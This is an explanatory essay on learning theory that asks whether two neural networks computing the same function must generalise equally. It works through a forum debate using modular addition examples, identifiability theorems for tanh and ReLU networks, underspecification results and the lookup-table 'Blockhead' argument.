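# Whether generalisation is a property of the computed function or of its implementation

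## The dispute and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives roughly the right outputs for a set of examples. Generalisation means success on inputs that were not among those examples. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. For example, one may store an answer for each input while the other calculates it. Whether two such networks must generalise equally well is a question for learning theory, which studies when success on examples carries over to new cases. The question also involves interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the programs that produce it.

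Two people raised the question directly in January 2026 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). The post defends the hypothesis that deep learning works because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. One of its main examples is a small network that learned to add numbers using trigonometry. A commenter called Artemy, whose forum profile gives his full name as Artemy Kolchinsky, liked the post but objected to its use of the word "program".

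Kolchinsky pointed out that in algorithmic information theory, a program is any string that makes a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can imitate every other) compute a function. A network's wiring and weights, together with a short interpreter, already fit that definition. All networks of one design are also programs of the same length, which is the number of weights times the number of bits that store each weight, so length cannot be used to tell good ones from bad ones. Kolchinsky suspected that Furman was really talking about simple functions, or functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which some short program can compute whether or not any network resembles that program. He thought this wording suited generalisation better too, because in his view generalisation depends only on the function a network computes and not on how the network implements it. He gave the example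 of modular arithmetic, where a lookup table and a Fourier-style network "generalize the same way, if they compute the same function".

The view that generalisation is a property of the computed function was in print by 2018. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) distinguished a training algorithm's behaviour in the space of weights from its behaviour in the space of functions, and wrote that the latter "is what determines properties of interest such as generalization".

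In his reply, Furman agreed that a network is trivially a program, and that "short program" and "simple function" are the same notion in Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction in which shorter programs carry more weight). But he distinguished three layers where Kolchinsky had two, adding an "effective program", the computation that the network actually carries out, between the parameters (the weights) and the function. He compared a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose generic grid of logic components an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration takes the same number of bits, yet some of the resulting circuits are far simpler than others, because parts of the grid are idle or duplicate one another. Networks also have idle parts, such as units that never respond to any input.

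Furman argued that the middle layer matters because of training. Two settings of the weights can implement the same function on every input and still behave quite differently if training continues, because each has different settings near it. He added that any notion of a simple function depends on implementations.

Furman's post granted that a network with a perfectly memorised table for modular addition computes the same function, on a finite set of inputs, as a network that uses trigonometry, and Kolchinsky did not dispute this. Furman argued that the two networks had nonetheless learned different programs. Kolchinsky answered that to claim a bias towards functions that generalise well is still to make a claim about the learned function, and that the search over effective programs is one possible explanation of that bias. Furman agreed, but added that functions do not generalise in isolation.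 The remaining disagreement is therefore narrower than the opening comments suggest, and some of it may be about what the words mean.

### From weights to functions

A network's architecture is the number of units it has, how they connect, and what operation each performs. In the simplest kind, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training changes the weights but not the architecture.

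Write $\theta$ for the complete list of weights. Once $\theta$ has definite values, the network computes one definite function, $f_\theta$. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave the name parameter-function map to the rule that takes the weights to the function:

$$\mathcal{M}:\Theta\to\mathcal{F},\qquad \theta\mapsto f_\theta$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of possible weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the architecture can express. Different settings can compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) both compute $6x$. They are two implementations of one function, though hardly two algorithms, since the procedure is the same.

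Gradient descent is the usual method of training. It begins from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training data. The gradient of the loss records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A step of training moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

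where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ a small step size. (In practice most people compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, and call the method stochastic gradient descent.) The loss depends on the weights only through the function, so two implementations of one function always have the same loss. The gradient is a statement about the neighbourhood of $\theta$, and two implementations need not have the same neighbourhood. This is the mechanism that Furman had in mind.

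Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every weight towards zero at each step. In its simplest form it amounts to adding a penalty $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Valle Pérez and colleagues list it among the regularisers, methods proposed for keeping a network from fitting its examples too closely. The penalty depends on the weights themselves, so in the toy network it is $37\lambda$ for the setting (1, 6) and $13\lambda$ for (2, 3), although both compute $6x$.

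### Modular addition as a test case

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With modulus 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and a sum that reaches 5 wraps round to 0, so 3 + 4 gives 2. There are 25 ordered pairs of numbers, and so 25 sums. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on 15 of them. The other ten, shown as question marks below, are the held-out data, which the experimenter keeps for testing the network later.

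| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | ? | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |

Real experiments use larger tables. Google's PAIR research group uses modulus 67 in its online explainer, and *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small network that adds modulo 113. With modulus 113 there are 12,769 pairs, and training might use 30 per cent of them. Researchers first reported grokking on tasks of this kind. Grokking is a jump in held-out accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect.

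A lookup table can store answers for all 25 pairs or only for the 15 training examples, in which case it has no sensible answer for the other 10. Kolchinsky's example needs the full table, since only that table can compute the same function as a network that adds correctly for every pair. His "Fourier-style" alternative represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. With modulus 5, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 and 4 become 216 and 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, and subtracting one full turn leaves 144 degrees, which represents 2. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that the researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues studied a network's weights and found that it did roughly this, using sines and cosines.

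Modular addition suits the dispute for three reasons. The set of inputs is finite, so an experimenter can check whether two networks give the same output on every input by running through the list, which nobody can do for photographs or English sentences. Everyone knows the true rule, so nobody disputes the right answer on a held-out pair. The networks are also small enough that people can sometimes work out which algorithm a given set of weights carries out. But modular addition is a very tidy problem, and a result about it may not carry over to untidy ones.

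### Risk, the generalisation gap and the learner

"Generalises well" can mean several things, and learning theory has separate quantities for them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the standard pair. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over inputs $x$ and their right answers $y$, let $\ell$ be a loss that scores a single answer, and let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples. Then the risk of a function $f$ and its average error on the training set are

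$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat R_S(f)=\frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\cdots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the generalisation gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,S)=R(f)-\hat R_S(f)$$

For most problems nobody knows $D$, and researchers have to estimate the risk from held-out examples. On the small addition table it is possible to work it out exactly. Let $D$ give each of the 25 pairs the same probability, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (Training itself needs a smoother loss, because a bare count of mistakes does not change when a weight moves by a hair.) Here are three functions, scored on the table above:

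| Function | Training error | Held-out error | Risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on the 15 training pairs, 0 on all others | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0 on every pair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The function in the bottom row answers 0 to everything and has no generalisation gap, because it is exactly as bad on the training pairs as on the whole table. A small gap therefore means only that performance on the training set is a fair guide to performance overall. Risk depends on a function and a distribution, and the gap also depends on a training set. $\theta$ appears in none of the formulas, which supports Kolchinsky as far as definitions go but leaves open which function training will produce.

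A learner is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a function: the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser (gradient descent or a variant) and any regularisation, such as weight decay. People also say that a learner generalises, meaning that the functions it returns tend to have low risk.

The training data alone do not determine which function the learner returns. Ten cells of the table are empty and each could hold any of five numbers, so $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ functions fit the 15 training pairs perfectly, and only one of them is correct addition. Their average held-out accuracy is 20 per cent, no better than guessing. A learner that does better must favour some of these functions over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias.

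The bias can come from any part of the learner. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) lists the architecture as one possible source, and the addition table shows how. Suppose an architecture assigns a list of learned values to each number, adds the lists for the two inputs, and passes on only the total. Such a network has to give 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 the same answer, whatever its weights. If it fits the training pairs, their mirror images determine six of the ten missing cells, and the number of candidate functions drops from nearly ten million to 125. The assumption that order does not matter came from the choice of architecture, not from the data.

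The question is pressing for large networks because they can fit almost any data. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers randomly labelled the images in CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, and found that networks memorised the random labels in not much more time than they took to learn the correct ones. The experiment also showed that networks could generalise well on the correct labels without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Neither the capacity to fit data nor explicit regularisation is therefore enough to explain why trained networks do well on new inputs. Many researchers, including Furman and Kolchinsky, look for the explanation in a bias towards simplicity, but they disagree about what has to be simple.

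Three questions remain. Must two networks that compute the same function generalise equally well, and in which sense of "generalise"? What do the experiments on modular addition show about this, given that all the inputs can be checked and the weights can be at least partly interpreted? If a preference for simplicity explains why networks generalise, should one measure simplicity by the function, the internal computation, or the number of parameters?

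## When two networks compute the same function

Kolchinsky's claim about the lookup table and the Fourier-style network applies only if the two compute the same function. Computing the same function could mean at least five things, which differ in which inputs count and how closely the outputs must match.

A network for modular addition usually outputs 113 scores, one for each possible answer from 0 to 112, and the experimenter takes the answer with the highest score. Two networks can therefore choose the same answer while producing quite different scores, so it matters how closely their outputs match.

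| Sense of "same function" | What has to match | With modulus 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on the training inputs | The scores on every training example | About 3,831 pairs |
| Equal on the test distribution | The scores on every input, except for a set of inputs with probability zero | Every pair that the test could draw |
| Equal on every permitted input | The scores on everything the task allows | 12,769 pairs |
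| Equal on all real inputs | The scores on any list of real numbers that the first layer can accept | Infinitely many points |
| Equal in their answers | Only the highest-scoring answer | Usually all 12,769 pairs |

Two networks that agree on all real inputs also agree on every permitted input, because a permitted input reaches the network as a list of numbers. Each number from 0 to 112 typically enters as 112 zeros and a single 1. A list halfway between those for 3 and 4 is also a real input, though no sum corresponds to it. Networks that agree on every permitted input also agree on the test distribution and on the training inputs. Agreement on the test distribution implies agreement on the training inputs if every training input has some chance of appearing in the test. The reverse implications do not hold in general. In modular addition, however, agreement on the test distribution does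 imply agreement on every permitted input if the test gives every pair some probability.

Networks that give the same scores on a set of inputs also give the same answers, but two networks can give the same answers with different scores on every input. This matters for training because the loss depends on the scores. Suppose that, with modulus 5, one network gives the right answer a score of 2 and another gives it 10, and both give the four wrong answers 0. The usual loss exponentiates the scores, divides each result by the total to get probabilities, and takes the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. The first network gives the right answer a probability of 0.65 and has a loss of 0.43. The second gives it 0.9998 and has a loss of 0.0002. Both answer correctly, but gradient descent can reduce the first network's loss much further. The rule that two implementations of one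 function have the same loss therefore holds only if "function" means the mapping from inputs to scores. A full lookup table can also compute the same function in this sense if it stores all 12,769 × 113 = 1,442,897 scores.

### How little the training pairs settle

With modulus 5, nearly ten million functions fitted the 15 training pairs. With modulus 113, a 30 per cent split puts about 3,831 pairs in the training set and leaves 8,938, and the same count, of answers only, gives

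$$113^{8938}$$

This number has 18,351 digits. On a random split, even an architecture that ignores the order of the two input numbers still allows about $113^{3180}$ of these functions. If two networks agree on the training inputs, we can therefore conclude almost nothing about whether they agree on the rest.

High test accuracy settles much more, but not everything. Among the functions that fit the training pairs, 8,938 × 112 = 1,001,056 give a wrong answer on exactly one held-out pair, so each has a risk of 1 in 12,769. An experimenter who tested one of these functions on 1,000 randomly drawn held-out pairs would miss the mistake about 89 per cent of the time.

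### When the function fixes the weights

If two networks agree on all real inputs, then in many cases their weights must also match, apart from a few changes that don't affect the function. Mathematicians call such weights identifiable, because anyone who knew the function could in principle recover them, up to those changes.

An early theorem of this kind, which Sussmann proved in 1992, concerns networks with one hidden layer of units that apply the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states it for the function

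$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\tanh(b_i x+c_i)$$

Here $h$ is the number of hidden units, and each unit has an incoming weight $b_i$, a bias $c_i$ and an outgoing weight $a_i$. Swapping two units does not change the function, because the order of a sum does not matter. Reversing the signs of all three of a unit's parameters does not change it either, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$ and the two minus signs cancel. Together these changes give $2^h\,h!$ parameter settings that compute the same function, or 48 for three units.

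Sussmann proved that there are no others, provided that the network is irreducible. A network is reducible if it meets any of these conditions:

- some unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so nothing depends on it;
- some unit has an incoming weight of zero, so it contributes only a constant;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias except that both signs are reversed.

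In each case a network with fewer units could compute the same function, and the spare unit means that many different weight settings compute it. Suppose two units both compute $\tanh(x)$ and have outgoing weights 1 and 2. Together they contribute $3\tanh(x)$, as would units with weights 10 and −7, or any other two numbers that add up to 3. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two weight settings that compute a reducible network's function are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same. Seven segments are enough if half the units could compute the function. Reducible networks make up a vanishing fraction of all weight settings, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that they may still matter in practice, because training does not choose weights at random and could favour solutions that need fewer units.

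In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel proved a similar result for tanh networks with several hidden layers. Their conditions exclude coincidences such as a weight of exactly zero or two weights in a simple whole-number ratio.

Many modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Reversing signs no longer preserves the function in these networks, but rescaling does. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, although the loss may become steeper or flatter around the new weights. The two settings of the toy network that computed $6x$ differed by such a rescaling.

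Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, showed that for some ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They assume that the inputs fill a bounded open region, that the layers never get wider from input to output, that the input and hidden layers have a width of at least two, and that there is one output. For every such architecture, there is at least one network such that any "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function on the region has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. General networks lack certain degenerate features, and almost all networks are general. The theorem does not cover every ReLU network, although the abstract alone could be read that way.

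The proof uses the folds in the function that a ReLU network computes. This function consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, where some unit switches on or off. Folds from first-layer units are straight, while folds from later units bend where they cross folds from earlier layers. If there are enough crossings, the bends can be used to identify the first-layer folds, and the position of each of these gives its unit's incoming weights up to scale. The proof then removes the first layer and repeats these steps on the rest of the network. Phuong and Lampert construct a network with enough crossings for this to work through every layer.

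Later work extends the result. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two particular deep networks that agree on a domain must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that, depending on the weights, a wide variety of further symmetries may exist. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the most general theorem so far, that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. Weights drawn at random therefore have a nonzero chance of being identifiable. The paper also constructs an open set of networks that need every unit to compute their function, but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing it. Even a network with no spare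 units may therefore not be identifiable, so it isn't safe to assume that any given trained network is.

### Where different algorithms become possible

If two networks' weights match up to reordering, sign flips or rescaling, their corresponding units play the same roles, and hardly anyone would say the networks use different algorithms. Kolchinsky and Furman have something to dispute only where the identifiability theorems do not apply. The theorems do not apply to modular addition, because its inputs are isolated points rather than a filled region, and the task does not constrain what the network does between those points.

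Addition modulo 2, where 1 + 1 wraps round to 0, is small enough to show this in full. Let the two numbers enter as $x$ and $y$, and write $[z]_+$ for the result of applying a ReLU to $z$. Here are two networks with two hidden units each:

$$A(x,y)=[x-y]_+ + [y-x]_+ \qquad\qquad B(x,y)=[x+y]_+ - 2\,[x+y-1]_+$$

Network A measures how far apart the two numbers are. Network B adds them and takes off 2 when both are 1.

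| $x$ | $y$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

A and B give exactly equal outputs on all four permitted pairs and different outputs on the input in the bottom row, which the task never uses. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units cannot turn A into B, because A's hidden units respond to the difference between the numbers and B's respond to their sum.

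A network with spare units can pass gradually from one method to the other. Four hidden units are enough to implement both A and B, and the output can be the mixture $tA+(1-t)B$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the network changes from pure B to pure A while its output on the four permitted pairs stays the same. At $t=1$, B's units have outgoing weights of zero.

Agreement on a finite set of inputs sometimes constrains a network more tightly than this. Grillo and Montúfar count the independent ways a network's function can vary by looking at its outputs on finite sets of inputs. For suitable weights, the outputs on some finite set are enough to detect every small change to the weights except rescaling. With modulus 113, equal scores on every pair would require 1,442,897 numbers to match, which seems unlikely for two separately trained networks.

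It is much easier for two networks to give the same answers. For each pair of inputs, the correct answer only has to score higher than the other 112, by any margin. If it does, any sufficiently small change to the weights leaves all 12,769 answers unchanged, so every such network lies in a region of weight space where all networks give the same answers. Comparisons between different algorithms for modular addition, such as those researchers call the Clock and the Pizza, usually involve networks that are equal in this weaker sense.

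### Equal accuracy with different functions

On larger problems, experimenters rarely show even that two networks give the same answers. They compare accuracy on a test set, and two networks can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same expected loss on the training distribution. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photographs in ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the other random choices in training. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on heavily corrupted versions of the same photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects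 in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across the 50 networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than twenty times as much. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also did not reliably predict which networks would cope best with the corruptions, since the correlations were weak and their confidence intervals included zero. A larger model with far more training data showed a similar pattern, with accuracy varying by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on those with altered contrast.

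The ResNet-50 networks computed different functions, even on the test distribution. On average, two of them disagreed on 16.0 per cent of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet ones. The results therefore do not show that implementations of one function can generalise differently, and Kolchinsky could accept every number in the table. Relying on test accuracy is still a problem, because different functions can have the same test accuracy and something as arbitrary as a random seed can determine which one the learner returns.

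D'Amour and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which parameters that fit the early data of an epidemic equally well lead to very different forecasts. In their model, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. By the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with under 5 per cent. The two settings give practically the same curve over the observed weeks but different curves afterwards, so the forecast depends on parameter values that the early data don't determine.

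### What experiments can establish about the inside

An experimenter who cannot tell two networks apart by their behaviour can look inside them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims about a system's inner workings a finite experiment can support, and how many trials those claims require.

In their set-up, the experimenter has a finite list of actions, such as setting an input or overwriting a hidden unit and then recording certain other units. Each action has finitely many possible outcomes. The mechanism $\theta$ is the system's rule for moving from one state to the next, and it fixes the probability of each outcome. Their main theorem assumes that every outcome always has positive probability and that the probabilities depend continuously on $\theta$. A claim has the form $F(\theta)>c$, where $F$ is a quantity that depends on the mechanism.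 A certificate of level $\alpha$ is a rule for when to assert the claim, such that the chance of ever asserting it when it is false is at most $\alpha$.

The theorem turns on one number, the information distance between the true mechanism and the mechanisms that would make the claim false:

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim (and any arbitrarily close to them), $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes of action $a$ under $\theta$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use that action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per trial for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The formula selects the mix of actions that gives the most evidence against whichever $\theta'$ is hardest to exclude.

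If $D^*$ is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs. If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. A procedure by He and colleagues approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $D^*=0.01$, the minimum is about 300 trials.

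One of their examples is a pair of four-unit systems. In the first, each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, with some chance of error. Suppose the experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it again two steps later. Its final value depends on units 2, 3 and 4 after one step, and each of those depended on the starting values of unit 1 and the other two. The starting value of unit 1 therefore enters the calculation three times and every other starting value twice. Values that enter a parity calculation twice cancel out, so without errors unit 1 would end with the value it started with. The second system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with some chance of error. They chose the error rates so that in both systems the output matches the input with a probability of about 0.578, whatever the other units were doing at the start.

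The two systems are nonetheless organised very differently inside. Integrated information, a measure of how much causal power a system loses when it is cut into parts, is 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain. No number of trials that set the input and read the output after two steps can establish that a system is of the first kind. Recording one interior unit distinguishes the two at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The systems also match only at that delay, and their outputs have different probabilities after one step or three. Like networks A and B, they match on a narrow set of measurements but differ on a wider one.

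The same researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to track whether a string of six binary digits had so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 networks were correct on all 64 possible strings, but they differed in how many hidden units carried the running result. To identify these units, the researchers copied the activity of selected units from a run on one string into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The smallest set for which this worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

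The networks may also have followed the same algorithm, since a network could hold the same running result in two units or in three. The count also depends on the threshold. In one network it fell from four to three between two training checkpoints because the best set of three units rose just above 90 per cent, while the answers hardly changed. He and colleagues found similar differences among GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seed. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of these models needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer to a simple grammatical task and others needed three, although all were right at least about 99 per cent of the time.

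Some claims of this kind take far more interventions to establish than others. One example is enough to certify that some set of at most $k$ heads is sufficient, and in the researchers' tests on seven larger language models this took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Certifying that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a single model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

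## The argument that equal functions generalise equally

Kolchinsky put his point about the lookup table and the Fourier-style network in a parenthesis. Written out in full, it is a short argument:

1. For a given loss and distribution of inputs, a network's risk depends on the network only through its outputs.
2. Two networks that compute the same function have the same outputs on every input that the distribution can draw.
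3. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same risk.

The first premise follows from the definition of risk, in which the weights do not appear. The second is what it means for two networks to be equal on the test distribution. The conclusion follows by substitution. If $f_\theta(x)=f_{\theta'}(x)$ for every such $x$, both networks have the same loss on every example, so the averages must be equal too:

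$$R(f_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta'}(x),y)\big]=R(f_{\theta'})$$

The conclusion follows from the definitions, and researchers often rely on the argument in passing. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues wrote in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that a certain change to a network's weights "will not affect the generalization, as the behavior of the function is identical". *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) makes the same inference about the same change.

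The strength of the conclusion depends on what the two networks share. If they give the same answers but different scores, they have the same error rate, but their risks can differ under the usual training loss. The two modulus-5 networks, for example, had losses of 0.43 and 0.0002. If the networks match only on the permitted inputs, they can perform differently on a distribution that includes other inputs. Networks A and B for addition modulo 2 gave 0 and 1 at the point halfway between the permitted inputs.

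Two networks that compute the same function are guaranteed the same generalisation gap only if they also share a training set. The modulus-5 function that was right on 15 pairs and answered 0 to the rest has a risk of 0.32 whichever pairs the network was trained on. Its gap is 0.32 if the training set was those 15 pairs, where its error is 0, and −0.48 if it was the other ten, where its error is 0.80.

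### The full lookup table

Suppose an experimenter has a network that adds correctly modulo 113 by the Fourier algorithm, which works with angles on circles. She runs it on all 12,769 pairs and records its scores. She can then build a second network that only looks the scores up. It has one hidden unit for each pair of numbers $(i,j)$, and that unit computes

$$[x_i+y_j-1]_+$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the first number is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_j$ is 1 if the second number is $j$ and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 for the pair $(i,j)$ and 0 for every other pair. Its 113 outgoing weights are the recorded scores for that pair.

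The two networks have nothing in common internally, but they produce the same scores on every permitted input, so their risk is equal under any distribution over the 12,769 pairs. This holds even if the test draws only from the 144 pairs in which both numbers exceed 100.

A lookup table that stores only the training examples computes a different function from the full table. The experimenter could make one by deleting the 8,938 units for the held-out pairs. If it answers 0 by default on those pairs, it is right for one in 113 of them, and its risk is about 0.69. People may resist the argument because "lookup table" suggests this smaller table.

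It also seems odd to say that the full table generalises, since it already contains every case. Storing 3,831 training examples could not have produced it. Somebody had to supply the other 8,938 answers, either by putting every pair in the training set or, as here, by copying them from a network that already had them right. The claim seems odd because of where the table came from, but risk does not depend on that.

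### The risk of a function and the risk of a learner

Furman objected along these lines in the comments under *Deep learning as program synthesis*. He wrote that a function by itself "doesn't generalize or fail to generalize", because generalisation is a property of the whole learning procedure.

Learning theory has a quantity for this too. Let $A$ be a learner, $S$ a randomly drawn training set and $\omega$ the random seed. The learner returns the function $A(S,\omega)$, and its expected risk is the average risk of the functions it returns:

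$$\bar R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{S,\omega}\big[R(A(S,\omega))\big]$$

Two simple learners show how this differs from the risk of a single function. A memoriser builds the lookup network from the pairs in its training set and outputs 0 for every other pair. A rule-finder considers all functions $(ua+vb) \bmod 113$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs and $u$ and $v$ are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and returns the one that fits the training pairs. Two pairs determine $u$ and $v$ unless one is a multiple of the other modulo 113, and any 3,831 different pairs include two that determine them.

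| Training set | Expected risk of the memoriser | Expected risk of the rule-finder |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,769 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| 3,831 pairs at random | 0.69 | 0 |

Both learners return correct addition when the training set contains every pair. Kolchinsky is right that this function has one risk, whichever learner produced it and however it is implemented. When the training set contains only 30 per cent of the pairs, the memoriser does badly and the rule-finder still makes no mistakes. Furman is right that nobody could discover this difference by studying the function that both learners return from the full set. The two claims are compatible because Kolchinsky and Furman use "generalise" for different quantities.

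A learner's expected risk is the average risk of the functions it returns across training sets and seeds. If two learners return the same function for every training set and seed, they have the same expected risk, however much their weights differ. Implementation can therefore affect a learner's risk only by affecting which function it returns. It may well do so, because two networks that compute the same function partway through training may compute different functions by the end. The argument does not apply to them once their functions differ.

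Even expected risk may not capture everything Furman had in mind. A learner that ignores its data and always returns correct addition has zero expected risk on the addition task, though it has learned nothing. If the training data came from subtraction modulo 113 instead, it would be wrong on 99.1 per cent of pairs, whereas the rule-finder would return subtraction and make no mistakes. To rank the rule-finder higher, one would have to average risk over tasks as well as training sets. Furman made a related point when he told Kolchinsky that good performance requires both a learner biased towards simplicity and real-world tasks that tend to have simple solutions.

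### Whether the table understands addition

Another objection is that the lookup network has no grasp of addition, whereas the Fourier network has at least something like one. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes his example, the "Blockhead", as a hypothetical system that mimics intelligence by memorising a massive table of inputs and outputs. Block argues that such a system could behave just as an intelligent one does without being intelligent. If so, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not on the behaviour alone.

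According to recent accounts of understanding in neural networks, whether a network understands depends partly on its internal workings. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, not just having a collection of facts. In what they call principled understanding, a model stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them.

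Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes compression part of the definition of understanding. He says a system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real patterns in the target and supports reliable predictions. A pattern is real if some finite description of it is more efficient than listing the data case by case, and also supports predictions clearly better than chance. The full lookup table predicts perfectly, but it is a case-by-case list. Its answers alone take up about 11 kilobytes at seven bits each, while the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" fits on one line. On Freeborn's account, the lookup network therefore understands nothing about addition.

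This doesn't count against the argument about risk. If a difference in understanding changes some output, the two networks do not compute the same function on a set of inputs that includes that case, and the second premise is false for them. If it changes no output, it cannot change the risk. On these accounts, understanding is a property of the implementation, and two networks with equal risk can differ in it to any degree.

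Freeborn also suggests why people conflate generalisation with understanding. Researchers often avoid the word "understanding" as too vague, and he thinks that arguments over whether networks generalise or merely memorise have become "proxy battles" over it. Someone who uses "generalises" to mean "has found the rule" will deny that the lookup network generalises, and will be right in that sense of the word.

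For most tasks, a complete lookup table would be too large to build. Even for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, it would need $10^{300}$ entries. A real system that only memorises must therefore leave out most cases, so it computes a different function from a system that has found the rule. On such tasks, a system's internal workings can be good evidence of its risk, even though risk isn't defined by them.

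### Flatness and the rescaling argument

Many researchers have tried to explain generalisation by properties of the trained weights. But two implementations of the same function have the same risk, so a property that can differ between them cannot by itself determine that risk.

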